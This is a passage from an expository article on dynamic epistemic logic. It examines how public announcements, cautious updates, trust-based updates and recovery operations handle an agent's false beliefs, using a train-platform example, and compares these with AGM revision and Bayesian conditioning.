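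False beliefs about another agent's beliefs can also cause trouble. Suppose Carol and Dan are waiting for a train, and neither knows whether it leaves from platform 1 (p). Dan, however, wrongly thinks Carol is sure that it does. The loudspeaker then announces that it does not. Both now correctly believe ¬p, and both are consistent. But at the world Dan still considers possible, Carol's only arrow led to a world where p was true, and the update has deleted that world. Dan now believes that Carol believes everything.

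Aucher's description of non-serial models fits this case: they are models in which it is not common belief that everyone is consistent. He therefore asks, besides whether the whole updated model is serial, whether the part reachable from the actual world is, by any number of arrows belonging to any agents. Worlds outside that part have no influence on what anyone believes in the actual world, or on what anyone believes about anyone else's beliefs. The thesis *Perspectives on belief and change*, also by Aucher, builds up the condition for the reachable part in stages. For a public announcement of ψ they are:

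- δ⁰ is ψ.
- δⁿ⁺¹ is true when ψ is true and every agent considers δⁿ possible and believes that ψ → δⁿ.

The formula δ¹ amounts to "ψ is true and every agent considers it possible", so it rules out an immediate loss of arrows. The example of Carol and Dan's train satisfies δ¹ but not δ², which requires Dan to believe that if the train does not leave from platform 1, then Carol considers that possible.

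In a model with n worlds, δⁿ guarantees that the whole reachable part stays serial, since no reachable world is more than n steps away. Keeping the entire model serial requires only that δ¹ hold at every world where ψ is true, because this condition covers each remaining world directly.

The number of stages has to grow with the model. Balbiani and colleagues prove this with an infinite chain of worlds numbered from 0, each with a single arrow to the next. If p is true at every world, announcing p is safe. If p is true only up to world n, announcing it leaves world n without an arrow. A formula with n nested belief operators has the same truth value at world 0 in both cases, because it depends only on worlds 0 to n. One therefore needs an operator that covers all depths at once, either the universal modality or common knowledge.

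No such test exists for confluence, even with the universal modality. If the same basic facts hold at y and y′ in the model where both lead to z, no formula can distinguish that model from one with y alone. However, deleting z destroys confluence in the first model and preserves it in the second.

### Sentences that are never safe

Announcing ¬p makes Ann's beliefs inconsistent, but it would not do this to someone who is unsure about p. Some other formulas cause inconsistency whoever the audience is. Aucher calls a formula φ crazy if it can be true and if, whenever it is true, at least one agent believes ¬φ. By the safety condition, no model remains serial after a public announcement of a crazy formula.

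Any true sentence of the form "ψ, and agent a believes ¬ψ" is crazy, because a believes ¬ψ and therefore also believes that the whole sentence is false. An example is "The train does not leave from platform 1, but Ann thinks it does." This is Fan's formula Wp, "she is wrong about p".

Aucher compares crazy sentences, which leave at least one person with inconsistent beliefs, to Moore's sentence, which becomes false once announced but leaves an unsure listener's beliefs consistent. He adds that crazy sentences are not "successful", meaning they are not always true after their announcement. Fan's theorem contradicts this if updated models may be non-serial, because Wp is crazy but still true after its announcement.

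Aucher finds it counterintuitive that an event should leave someone with inconsistent beliefs in every possible situation, and recommends avoiding such events in modelling. That advice protects the formalism but excludes too much. A helpful stranger would tell Ann, "You think it leaves from platform 1, but it doesn't", and a logic of belief change that excludes this sentence cannot describe its effect on her beliefs.

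### Private and half-heard news

Modelling private information requires the event models of Baltag, Moss and Solecki, in which agents have arrows between events as well as between worlds. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to occur. The worlds of the updated model are the pairs (w, e) where the precondition of e is true at w. An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) when she has one from w to v and one from e to f. This update also preserves reflexivity, transitivity and the Euclidean property but not seriality.

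Aucher's condition for the updated model to be serial requires that the event model be serial and that at least one event can happen at some world. At every world where an event e can happen, each agent must also consider possible a world where some event she might take e to be can happen. When there is only one event and everyone recognises it, this reduces to the condition for public announcements.

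Suppose someone whispers to Ann that the train does not leave from platform 1, and Bob doesn't notice. The model has two events: the whisper, with precondition ¬p, and "nothing happens", which can occur in any world. Ann recognises the whisper. She considers no ¬p-world possible, so her beliefs become inconsistent, just as they did with the loudspeaker. Bob takes the event to be "nothing happens", so he keeps all his beliefs.

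Now suppose that the loudspeaker says "not platform 1", but it crackles and Ann cannot tell whether it said that or "platform 1". We model this with two events, "platform 1" with precondition p and "not platform 1" with precondition ¬p, and Ann's arrows lead from each event to both. The world she considers possible, pq, meets the precondition of "platform 1", so after the update she still has one arrow, which leads to the pair of pq and "platform 1". Her beliefs therefore stay consistent, but she believes that the loudspeaker confirmed what she already thought, and she goes to the wrong platform.

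## What a correction should do to a learner's beliefs

Ann believed everything after hearing the clear loudspeaker, and after hearing the crackling one she was consistent but still wrong about the platform. A sensible traveller would conclude that she had made a mistake, look for another platform and still expect the train at noon. Rational agents often hold false beliefs, and much of learning is replacing them. A logic in which even perfect reasoners cannot do this is at best a partial model of rational belief. To identify exactly what it lacks, we need a theory of belief change that covers mistakes.

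### Adding a belief and revising one

The standard theory is the work of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. They represent an agent's beliefs as a belief set, a set S of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with clarifying this idealisation: the set holds what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has drawn the consequences. AGM theory has three operations:

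- Expansion, S + φ, adds φ and everything that follows from it together with S. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, S − φ, removes φ, along with enough other sentences that φ no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, S ∗ φ, adds φ and removes whatever stands in the way of consistency.

The Levi identity links revision, contraction and expansion: S ∗ φ = (S − ¬φ) + φ. To revise with φ, an agent first gives up ¬φ and then adds φ.

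Ann's belief set about the train consists of all the consequences of p ∧ q. If she expands it with ¬p, it contains both p and ¬p, and therefore every sentence. If she revises it with ¬p instead, she gives up p before adding ¬p, which avoids the contradiction.

A truthful public announcement is an expansion. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, trace the comparison to work by van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi in 2005. For plain facts, the match is exact. Where φ is true, the reduction axioms reduce [φ!]Bψ to B(φ → ψ), so the agent believes ψ after the announcement exactly when she already believed φ → ψ. Her belief set S contains φ → ψ exactly when ψ follows from S together with φ, meaning that ψ belongs to S + φ. If S contains ¬φ, then S + φ is the set of all sentences, so after the announcement the agent believes everything (B⊥).

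Expansion satisfies seven of AGM theory's eight postulates for revision. It fails the one that van Benthem and Smets list as Vacuity, which allows S ∗ φ to be inconsistent only if φ is a contradiction. Two of the other postulates, Inclusion and Preservation, together imply that S ∗ φ equals S + φ whenever S does not contain ¬φ. So expansion and revision differ only when the new information contradicts an old belief.

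Levi's reading could soften the result, since Ann would be committed to every sentence without believing them all. But a person who notices such a commitment withdraws something, and a logic with only expansion has no operation for that.

### Four tests for a repair

AGM theory suggests four things to ask of any repair. The table applies them to Ann after the standard announcement of ¬p.

| Test | Basis in AGM theory | Ann after the standard announcement |
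|---|---|---|
| She stays consistent. | Vacuity | Fails: she believes ⊥. |
| She accepts the correction. | Success: S ∗ φ contains φ | Believes ¬p, but also p |
| She keeps unrelated beliefs, such as q. | The aim of giving up as little as possible | Believes q, but also ¬q |
| She can be corrected again. | Revision applies to every belief set | Fails: no later announcement changes her beliefs. |

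An agent who believes everything meets the second and third tests trivially, so they count only for an agent who passes the first.

Acceptance is open to dispute. Van Benthem and Smets call Success the most controversial postulate on the list once sentences can be about beliefs, because announcing a sentence like Moore's can make it false. That difficulty does not affect ¬p, which is a plain fact. They also remark that Success lets the latest piece of information override a long record of evidence against it. This objection applies to Ann, who might reasonably doubt the loudspeaker if she had checked the timetable ten times. Van Ditmarsch counts rejecting the new information as one of two ways to stay consistent, the other being to drop old beliefs. Acceptance is still a fair test for a theory of correction, because the announcement is true and an agent who rejects it stays wrong, however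 good her reasons.

The test about unrelated beliefs asks for more than the eight postulates guarantee. Preservation protects old beliefs only when the new information is compatible with them. When Ann gives up p, she has to admit at least one world where p is false, and the postulates leave open which:

- If she admits ¬pq, she believes ¬p and q after the revision.
- If she admits ¬p¬q, she believes ¬p and ¬q.
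- If she admits both, she believes ¬p and has no opinion about the time.

All three outcomes are compatible with the postulates. Van Benthem and Smets describe rational monotonicity, a rule that AGM revision obeys, as the idea that an agent who believes p and q still believes q after revising with ¬p. The second outcome shows that the rule does not guarantee this. Ann's Kripke model does not determine the outcome either, because her only accessible world is pq and the model does not specify which worlds she would consider possible if pq were eliminated. A repair that passes this test must therefore get that information from somewhere else.

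An AGM agent can recover even from believing everything. The Consistency postulate requires that revising the set of all sentences with a consistent φ gives a consistent set, whereas an announcement can never lead an agent out of B⊥. However, the original AGM theory places few constraints on how one revision relates to the next. To test whether a repair handles successive corrections, suppose Ann is also wrong about the time, so the actual world is ¬p¬q. She hears ¬p and later ¬q, both true, and should end up consistently believing both. In a harder version, the first announcement is mistaken, and a later one must be able to restore her belief in p.

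### The defence that the logic is about knowledge

Plaza designed the logic for knowledge, and nobody can know a falsehood. False beliefs are therefore outside its scope, and mishandling them is no more a defect than being unable to describe a change of platform. The closure of S5 under truthful announcements supports this defence, and so does AGM theory. For an S5 agent, expansion with a plain fact is the same as revision, and the standard update meets all eight AGM postulates.

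Van Benthem and Smets blame the way logicians have reused the system, taking an "easy route" that keeps the logic unchanged but reads its knowledge operator as belief. An agent whose beliefs are contradicted is then "shattered". They dismiss the existing patches as ad hoc and recommend richer models, in which an agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds.

The defence is sound for S5, but many people also use the logic for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines public announcement logic as the study of "knowledge, belief, and public communication", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dynamic epistemic logic is not limited to S5 knowledge. Designers of planning programs, discussed below, routinely use it for belief.

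A modeller also cannot always keep false beliefs out by starting with an S5 model. Before Dan secretly looked at the coin, he and Carol could both have been S5 agents. Afterwards, Carol wrongly believed that he had not looked. Any event that someone fails to notice can have this effect, so starting with S5 is safe only if everyone notices everything that happens. Engineers build fault-tolerant systems because they cannot rely on such conditions, and Cignarale and Kuznets want the agents in these systems to be able to recover by themselves.

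### The corresponding gap in probability theory

Bayesian agents, who have degrees of belief, run into a similar difficulty. When such an agent learns E, her new probability for H is her old probability for H and E together, divided by her old probability for E:

P(H | E) = P(H ∧ E) / P(E).

If Ann is certain that the train leaves from platform 1 at noon, the world pq has probability 1 and the other three have probability 0. After she hears ¬p, her new probability for q would be P(q ∧ ¬p) / P(¬p), which is 0/0 and so undefined.

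In both theories, the announcement eliminates the only possibility she had taken seriously. The Bayesian must then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, which is impossible when they are all 0. The logic has no such step, so it leaves her with an empty set of worlds. The undefined Bayesian result seems preferable because it makes the failure visible, whereas the logic's result looks like any other. Van Benthem and Smets note that in probabilistic dynamic epistemic logic, which combines the two theories, the definition of the update has to exclude a zero denominator.

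A Bayesian also can't lose certainty by conditioning, because if P(p) = 1 and P(E) > 0, then P(p | E) = 1. Hansson (2023), in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*, calls this unrealistic and points out that it makes standard Bayesian revision incompatible with theories in which agents can give up full beliefs. Ann is in a similar position, since no series of true announcements can take her consistently from believing p to believing ¬p.

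A Bayesian can reply that nobody should be certain of a train's platform. Suppose that Ann gives p a probability of 0.99 and q a probability of 0.95, and treats them as independent. When she hears ¬p, her probability for q stays at 0.95, because 0.0095 / 0.01 = 0.95. She passes all four tests. This approach does not carry over directly to the logic, because in a Kripke model Ann believes p only if she has excluded every world where p is false.

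The obvious way to combine the two is to say that Ann believes whatever she finds probable enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on the subject describes a theory that equates belief with a probability at or above a fixed threshold, and that also requires an agent who believes two statements to believe their conjunction. These demands can conflict. With a threshold of 0.95, Ann believes p and believes q, but she does not believe p ∧ q, which has a probability of only 0.9405. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the conflict but brings back the division by zero.

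The other option is to extend conditioning to events of probability zero. Makinson, one of the founders of AGM theory, has used it to show why one might want to go beyond the ratio formula. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022) propose a rule for agents who learn of an event they had thought impossible. The agent has an ordered list of probability distributions. She adopts the first one that gives the event a positive probability and applies Bayes' rule. Ann's first distribution puts everything on pq. If her second gives ¬pq a probability of 0.95 and ¬p¬q a probability of 0.05, she switches to it when she hears ¬p and still expects the train at noon. Whether she keeps q depends on that second distribution. The list plays the same role for probabilities as a plausibility ranking of worlds plays for belief.

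### Programs that plan what people will believe

The failure has practical consequences in epistemic planning. Hu (2025), in *Seen Is Believing*, describes this as planning that takes account of knowledge and possibly false belief, and considers it crucial where several agents, or people and machines, interact. A planning program takes a model of the initial situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. When the program uses dynamic epistemic logic, the actions are event models, and the goal can be a formula such as B¬p, "Ann believes that the train does not leave from platform 1".

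For this goal, a program could return the plan "announce ¬p". The plan formally succeeds because B¬p is true after the announcement. But it would also achieve the goal that Ann believes the train leaves from platform 1 at midnight, or that she believes anything else.

If the programmer also requires Ann's beliefs to stay consistent, no plan of purely informative actions achieves B¬p, because such actions can copy or delete the only world Ann considers possible but cannot change the facts in it. The program would then report that the task is impossible, although any member of the station staff could do it.

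Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) adopt a general rule of this kind in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*. They count a plan as valid only if every state it passes through satisfies the axioms of the chosen logic, and they cite the loss of axiom D in KD45 as a well-known example of why such a rule is necessary. Under KD45, their rule excludes plans that succeed by making someone's beliefs inconsistent, but it also leaves Ann's mistake uncorrected. They leave revision techniques for their own logics to later work.

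Son, Pham and Pontelli (2024), in *On Dealing with False Beliefs and Maintaining KD45n Property*, treat the inability to correct false beliefs as a problem in its own right. In their example, a coin lies heads up, and an agent who believes it shows tails looks at it while two others watch. The update removes all her arrows at the actual world, so she ends up believing everything, just as she would if it were publicly announced that the coin shows heads.

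Their remedy applies when an agent recognises an event, but none of the worlds she considers possible fits any event she thinks may be happening. It gives her an arrow from the new actual world to itself. This keeps her consistent, but with this change alone she would learn too much. If Ann's train left at ten past twelve, her new arrow would lead to ¬p¬q, and an announcement about the platform would make her believe that the train does not leave at noon.

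Son and colleagues therefore also add arrows between two such new worlds if a chain of the agent's old arrows, followed in either direction, connects them. In Ann's model every old arrow leads to pq, so ¬pq and ¬p¬q are connected through it, and after the announcement she considers both possible. Her beliefs are consistent, she believes ¬p and she can still learn the time, but she no longer believes q.

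The result changes if the arrows from the two worlds where q is false lead to p¬q instead of pq. At the actual world, Ann has the same beliefs as in the earlier model, including her beliefs about her own beliefs. But no chain now connects ¬pq with ¬p¬q, so she keeps q. In the new model, Ann would be right about the time whatever it was, so she has good reason to keep that belief. Under this rule, then, whether she keeps q depends on arrows from worlds that she does not consider possible, and a modeller who usually ignores those arrows would have to draw them with care.

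Son and colleagues prove that their rule keeps KD45 models KD45 for most event models in the recent planning literature. They also compare it with the planning language mA\*, which corrects the agents' arrows before applying the update. In one of their examples, mA\* lets an agent learn a fact that nobody told her. When they wrote, no epistemic planner used their rule.

### When a robot should correct a person

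A program that can correct people must decide which of their mistakes to correct. Bolander and Grosinger (2026), in *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, imagine a robot, Rob, who helps a person called Hanna. She believes that a dispenser contains sugar, when it contains salt, and that the car parked behind her house is red, when it is blue. Rob should tell her about the salt if she is about to put it in her coffee, but he may never have a reason to mention the car.

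They call an announcement relevant to a planned series of actions if three conditions hold:

- Hanna's present situation is not undesirable.
- The actions will lead to an undesirable outcome, and she expects them not to.
- If Rob makes the announcement first and the actions still lead to that outcome, she will expect it.

"It is salt" meets these conditions. "The car is blue" would meet them too if the update only deleted worlds and Hanna were as sure of her beliefs as Ann is. The announcement would contradict one of Hanna's beliefs, so she would believe everything, including that her coffee will taste disgusting. Bolander and Grosinger avoid this by using models that rank worlds by plausibility. Announcing "it is salt" makes the salt world the most plausible one for Hanna without deleting any others.

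Bolander and Grosinger meet the same kind of triviality when they try to express Hanna's expectations. The formula "Hanna believes that, after Rob announces salt, ψ" is true for every ψ, even "it is sugar", because in the world she believes in, the dispenser contains sugar and Rob could not sincerely make the announcement. The reduction axiom for belief has the same form, since it refers to Ann's earlier belief B[¬p!]ψ, which she holds for every ψ. Bolander and Grosinger introduce a separate operator for expectation and evaluate it in the situation after the actions, so that it accounts for how the announcement changes Hanna's mind.

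For undesirable outcomes that are plain facts, such as disgust or a burnt tongue, they prove that a program can find a relevant announcement, if one exists, in time polynomial in the size of the updated model. Finding the shortest one is harder, because it involves finding the shortest formula equivalent to a given one, which is NP-hard.

The timing of a correction matters too. If Rob speaks before Hanna has thought of having coffee, he may only annoy her, since she may never use the dispenser. If he waits until she has poured, she can still avoid the taste, but she has to make a new cup. After her first sip, she already knows about the salt. If she is on the phone, he should wait until she finishes the call, though he might well interrupt to remind her to take her insulin.

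## Updates that block or ignore an unbelievable correction

Ann ends up believing everything because the update deletes the only world she considers possible. Two repairs prevent this while leaving Kripke models as they are. In one, an announcement that would leave someone without arrows cannot take place. In the other, the announcement takes place, but anyone who believes the opposite ignores it.

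### Blocking the announcement

Balbiani and colleagues start from the logic that the modeller has chosen. Let C be the class of models that meet its conditions, such as all serial models for KD. They add one requirement to the standard truth clause:

The formula [φ!]ψ is true at w in M exactly when φ is false at w in M, M|φ is not in C, or ψ is true at w in M|φ.

An announcement of φ can therefore take place only if φ is true and the updated model still belongs to C. Otherwise [φ!]ψ is vacuously true for every ψ, as it already was when φ is false.

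The reduction axioms now need a formula f(φ) that is true exactly when M|φ belongs to C. The axiom for conjunction stays the same, and the others become:

- facts: [φ!]p ↔ (φ ∧ f(φ) → p)
- negation: [φ!]¬ψ ↔ (φ ∧ f(φ) → ¬[φ!]ψ)
- belief: [φ!]Bₐψ ↔ (φ ∧ f(φ) → Bₐ[φ!]ψ)
- universal modality: [φ!]∀ψ ↔ (φ ∧ f(φ) → ∀[φ!]ψ)

For S5, K45 and S4.3, deleting worlds never breaks their conditions, so f(φ) is ⊤ and the axioms reduce to the old ones. For KD and KD45, f(φ) is the earlier safety condition that every agent considers φ possible wherever φ is true. The formula f(φ) must not contain more nested announcements than φ does, or the rewriting might never end. This rules out defining f(φ) as "φ can be announced", which would be circular.

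The new axioms give complete proof systems for KD and KD45 with announcements, and they stop KD from collapsing into a logic in which every belief is true. The proof of that collapse relied on the equivalence [¬φ!]⊥ ↔ φ, which means that ¬φ cannot be announced only where it is false. Under the new clause, ¬φ also cannot be announced where the announcement would break the conditions, so the equivalence becomes [¬φ!]⊥ ↔ (φ ∨ ¬f(¬φ)). Where the simpler safety test for a single KD45 agent applies, the right-hand side amounts to φ ∨ Bφ, and the last line of the proof changes from Bφ → φ to the trivial Bφ → (φ ∨ Bφ). Necessitation is sound again because every update that takes place leads to a model in C.

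The method does not extend to S4.2. The truth clause still makes sense there, but no formula can express whether an update preserves confluence, so f does not exist. Density raises the same problem. Balbiani and colleagues suggest adding a constant to the language that is true exactly in the models of C, and leave open how to axiomatise the resulting logic.

Announcing ¬p would remove all of Ann's arrows, so the announcement cannot take place, even though ¬p is true at the actual world. She remains consistent and still believes that her train leaves from platform 1. The law Bφ → [¬φ!]B⊥ still holds, but only because ¬φ cannot be announced when Bφ is true.

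This is hard to accept as a description of a railway station, because a loudspeaker works whatever Ann believes. It makes more sense as a rule that speakers should say nothing that would leave a listener with inconsistent beliefs, and Burigana and colleagues' rule for valid plans has the same effect. The rule for speakers is still too strict. Suppose Bob, who has no opinion about the platform, is waiting beside Ann. The announcement would help Bob and do him no harm, but the updated model has to be serial for every agent, so Ann's mistaken belief makes the announcement impossible.

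A mistake in a world that nobody considers possible can also block an announcement. This happens in the earlier model with worlds 0, 1 and 2, where the only world that would lose its arrow is one that the agent at world 0 does not consider possible.

Adding a condition to a class of models normally preserves every valid formula and may add new ones, but here it can remove some. The formula ¬p → ¬[¬p!]⊥ means that if ¬p is true, someone can announce it. It is valid for K45 but not for KD45, although every KD45 model is a K45 model. Balbiani and colleagues make the same point with strictly ordered worlds, by comparing orders of at least two worlds with orders of at least three.

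### Ignoring the announcement

In Steiner's *A system for consistency preserving belief change* (2006), the announcement still takes place, but agents reject it if they believe its negation and accept it otherwise. Barteld Kooi and Bryan Renne proposed a more general system in 2011, and their name for this kind of update, "cautious update", is still used.

Cautious update keeps all the worlds. An agent's arrow from w to v survives an update with φ exactly when

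φ is true at v, or the agent believes ¬φ at w.

If the agent believes ¬φ at w, the update keeps all her arrows from w. Otherwise it keeps only those that lead to φ-worlds, as in a believed announcement. Li and van Eijck (2022), in *Public Announcements, Public Lies and Recoveries*, test whether she believes ¬φ at v, the world an arrow leads to, instead of at w. The result is the same, because an introspective agent has the same beliefs at w as at every world she considers possible from w.

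Steiner's own definition also covers statements made to only part of the population. It uses two copies of every world and leaves the arrows in the first copy unchanged. In the second copy, the arrows of the people who hear the statement follow the rule above, while everyone else's arrows lead back to the first copy, where nobody has said anything.

Write [φᶜ]ψ for "after a cautious update with φ, ψ is true". Since the update can always take place, the axiom for facts is simply [φᶜ]p ↔ p. The axiom for belief has one part for each reaction:

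[φᶜ]Bψ ↔ (B¬φ → B[φᶜ]ψ) ∧ (¬B¬φ → B(φ → [φᶜ]ψ)).

The rule preserves seriality because it never removes an agent's last arrow from a world. If the agent believes ¬φ at a world in a serial model, she keeps all her arrows from that world, of which there is at least one. If she does not believe ¬φ there, then φ is true at some world accessible to her, and she keeps the arrow to it.

Cautious update preserves transitivity and the Euclidean property if the old model has both. For transitivity, suppose the arrows from w to v and from v to u survive the update. The old model was transitive, so it had an arrow from w to u. If the agent believed ¬φ at w, this arrow survives. If she did not, then she did not believe ¬φ at v either, because the old model was Euclidean. So the arrow from v to u survived only because φ was true at u, and the arrow from w to u survives for the same reason. The argument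 for the Euclidean property is similar. The class of KD45 models is therefore closed under cautious update, and Steiner proves that his axiom system, which includes D and necessitation, is complete.

His example is a game in which three players hold one card each, an Ace and two Queens. Player 1 holds the Ace and secretly tells player 2 that he doesn't. Player 2 has a Queen, so she considers this possible and believes it. Player 1 also hears the statement but ignores it because he believes the opposite. If the update had made both players believe the statement, player 1 would have ended up believing everything. If player 2 had held the Ace and player 1 had claimed to have it, she would have ignored him.

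Ann already believes p when the loudspeaker announces ¬p, so she ignores the announcement and none of her arrows change. Her beliefs stay consistent, and she is still right about the time and wrong about the platform. Bob, beside her, learns that the train does not leave from platform 1, which he could not do under the update that made the announcement impossible. He also correctly believes that Ann still believes p.

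Ann's beliefs about Bob do change. At pq, the world she considers possible, Bob had no opinion about the platform, so he accepts the announcement there too. Ann now believes that Bob believes ¬p and that the loudspeaker has misled him. Van Ditmarsch describes the same effect for listeners who consider it possible that someone else is undecided. Ann therefore ignores only the content of the announcement, since she still notices that it happened.

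### Three kinds of listener

Van Ditmarsch distinguishes listeners by what they do with a statement that contradicts their beliefs:

- A credulous listener accepts it, even at the price of inconsistency. Believed announcements describe her.
- A sceptical listener rejects it and keeps her beliefs about the facts. Cautious update describes her.
- A revising listener accepts it and gives up whatever beliefs stand in its way.

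He illustrates the second kind with the Grimm brothers' tale that gives his paper its title. The tale describes a crab chasing a hare and a cow that has climbed onto a roof, and listeners believe none of it.

He models sceptical listeners with an event model. For one listener, three events are enough: φ is true and she considers φ possible, φ is false and she considers φ possible, or she believes ¬φ. In the first two cases she takes the announcement to be true, and in the third she ignores it. With two listeners, the number of events rises to seven, because one may accept the announcement while the other rejects it.

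A sceptical listener may also fail to use the evidence in a lie. In van Ditmarsch's version of the puzzle about consecutive numbers, both players know that the numbers start at 0. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. She lies to him, "I know your number." Bill thinks that she has 2 or 4, and in neither case could she know his number, so he does not believe her. If she had 4, she would have known that he could not believe the lie. If she had 2, she would have thought that he might have 1, in which case he could have believed it. A person in Bill's place would therefore suspect that she has 2, but in the logic he is as undecided about her number as before.

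### The first statement wins

Once a cautious agent has accepted a plain fact, nobody can talk her out of it. Li and van Eijck prove that, for every φ without belief operators,

¬B¬φ → [φᶜ][¬φᶜ]Bφ.

If she considers φ possible, then after hearing φ and then ¬φ she believes φ. The first update makes her believe φ, and the second does not remove that belief. Announcements do not change facts, so φ is equivalent to [¬φᶜ]φ. Since she believes φ, she also believes [¬φᶜ]φ, and the part of the belief axiom that covers rejected statements then gives [¬φᶜ]Bφ. Steiner shows more generally that no series of announcements can remove a belief about plain facts.

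The order in which such an agent hears things can therefore affect what she ends up believing. Suppose that Bob, who has no opinion, hears two conflicting statements about the platform, p and ¬p. If he hears p first, he keeps only the arrows to pq and p¬q, so he believes p and ignores ¬p. If he hears ¬p first, he keeps only the arrows to ¬pq and ¬p¬q, so he believes ¬p and ignores p. The table compares him with the other kinds of listener.

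| Bob hears | Credulous Bob believes | Sceptical Bob believes | Revising Bob believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, then ¬p | everything | p | ¬p |
| ¬p, then p | everything | ¬p | p |

The sceptical Bob keeps the first statement and the revising Bob the last. Neither result depends on which statement is true.

This matters for lies, Li and van Eijck's main subject. If everyone in an audience is undecided about p, the first speaker determines what they all believe about it, and a later true correction has no effect. But the first speaker does not necessarily create common belief, because one listener may suspect that another was already sure of the opposite and ignored the announcement. To undo an accepted lie, Li and van Eijck need a separate operation that restores lost possibilities.

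The result can also depend on whether the speaker makes one announcement or two. Suppose Bob has accepted ¬p and is still unsure about the time. If someone tells him "platform 1 at noon", he rejects the whole sentence, because it is false at both worlds he considers possible. If the same person says "platform 1" and then "noon", he ignores the first statement and accepts the second. He learns the time of his train only in the second case, although the speaker has told him the same things in both.

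### How the two repairs score

| Test | Blocking | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays consistent. | Passes | Passes |
| She accepts the correction. | Fails: nobody can announce ¬p. | Fails: she hears ¬p and still believes p. |
| She keeps unrelated beliefs, such as q. | Passes | Passes |
| She can be corrected again. | Fails | Fails |

Both repairs pass the third test only because Ann's beliefs about the train do not change. In the fourth test, if she is also wrong about the time, announcing ¬q fails to correct her, just as announcing ¬p does. Agents can still learn about things they have no opinion about, but they cannot replace one opinion with another, as a correction requires.

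Steiner acknowledges that a cautious agent may accept a falsehood and then reject the truth, but replies that this happens in practice when people do not know whether a source is reliable. He presents the system as the first part of a theory of revision. He plans to add a contraction operation and then define revision by the Levi identity.

Ignoring a statement is reasonable when the listener's own belief has better support than the speaker's word. The card player who holds the Ace is right to ignore someone else who claims to have it, because she can see her own card. Cautious update would equally protect a belief based on a single rumour, because a Kripke model does not record the reasons for a belief.

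Ignoring the correction also treats sources inconsistently. Ann disregards the loudspeaker when it contradicts her about the platform. If it then announced that the train has a buffet car, about which she has no opinion, she would accept this without question. A sensible person who thought a source had just made an error would trust it less on the next point.

### Letting trust decide

A listener could instead decide whether to accept an announcement based on who makes it. In *Trust-based belief change*, Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel build a logic in which each agent trusts each speaker on a given statement to some degree, or not at all. If she has any trust in the speaker on a statement, announcing it affects her beliefs about the facts, even if it contradicts them. Otherwise, those beliefs stay the same.

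Their models extend Kripke models by having each agent give every world a number from 0 to a fixed maximum, which measures how exceptional she finds that world. She believes whatever is true at every world she gives 0. The strength of her belief in φ is the lowest number she gives to any world where φ is false.

Lorini and colleagues study two policies for an agent who trusts the speaker on φ to degree α. Under the additive policy, she lowers the exceptionality of all φ-worlds by the same amount, so that the least exceptional one gets 0, and raises that of all ¬φ-worlds by α. Under the compensatory policy, she lowers the exceptionality of the φ-worlds by only α. She raises that of the ¬φ-worlds by α if φ was compatible with her beliefs and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Both policies keep all values within the scale.

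Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 5, Ann trusts the loudspeaker about ¬p to degree 1, and her numbers are those in the second column below. She hears ¬p one or more times.

| World | Before | Additive, heard once | Compensatory, heard once | Compensatory, three times | Compensatory, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pq | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p¬q | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ¬pq | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
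| ¬p¬q | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ann believes | p, q | ¬p, q | p, q | q | ¬p, q |

Under the additive policy, a little trust is enough to change her mind at once. Under the compensatory policy, the first announcement only weakens her belief in p from strength 3 to 2. After the third she has no opinion about the platform, and after the fourth she believes the truth. Her beliefs stay consistent throughout, and she still expects the train at noon. Without any trust, she would ignore the announcement however often it was repeated, as a cautious agent would.

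The order of announcements still matters when an agent trusts the speakers to different degrees. Suppose an investor has no opinion on whether a share will rise. He trusts Mary to degree 3 when she says that it will, and Jack to degree 1 when he says that it won't. Under the additive policy, he believes whoever speaks last. Under the compensatory policy, if Mary speaks first, he ends up believing her with strength 3 − 1 = 2. If Jack speaks first, the investor ends up with no opinion, because he adopts Jack's view with strength 1 and Mary's statement then cancels it without establishing her own.

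The degrees of trust stay fixed, because announcements change only the numbers assigned to the worlds. Even if the loudspeaker were wrong about platforms every day for a month, Ann would trust it about platforms as much as she did at the start.

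## Bringing back possibilities the agent had ruled out

Announcements never give an agent a new arrow, so Ann can accept the loudspeaker's correction only if some other operation first gives her an arrow to a world where the train does not leave from platform 1. Several repairs add such arrows, and they differ in how they choose which worlds the arrows lead to.

### Reopening the question before answering it

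Li and van Eijck derive the new arrows from Ann's existing model. They put two worlds in the same "knowledge cell" for an agent if her arrows from both lead to some common world. In a KD45 model, her arrows from both then lead to exactly the same worlds. Suppose w and u both have arrows to v, and w also has one to x. The Euclidean property gives an arrow from v to x, and transitivity then gives one from u to x. Her beliefs are therefore the same throughout a cell, so she can't tell from them which of its worlds she is in.

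To express this in the language, they add a converse belief operator, B⁻. The formula B⁻ψ is true at a world when ψ is true at every world with an arrow to it. Background knowledge is then

Kψ = BB⁻ψ,

which is true at w exactly when ψ is true throughout the cell of w. Every world belongs to its own cell, because seriality gives it at least one arrow. Background knowledge is therefore always true, like knowledge in S5. All of Ann's arrows lead to pq, so her four worlds form a single cell, and she has no background knowledge about the platform or the time.

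The recovery operation for φ keeps all the old arrows and adds one from each world to every φ-world in its cell. Li and van Eijck read it as the announcement "there is no evidence that φ is false". Their example is an FBI official's testimony that there was no evidence of coordinated postal voting fraud, after Donald Trump had said such voting could lead to fraud. The operation preserves all three KD45 conditions because every world in a cell gets the same new arrows and no new arrow leaves the cell.

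Write [φʳ]ψ for "after recovery for φ, ψ is true". The axiom for belief is

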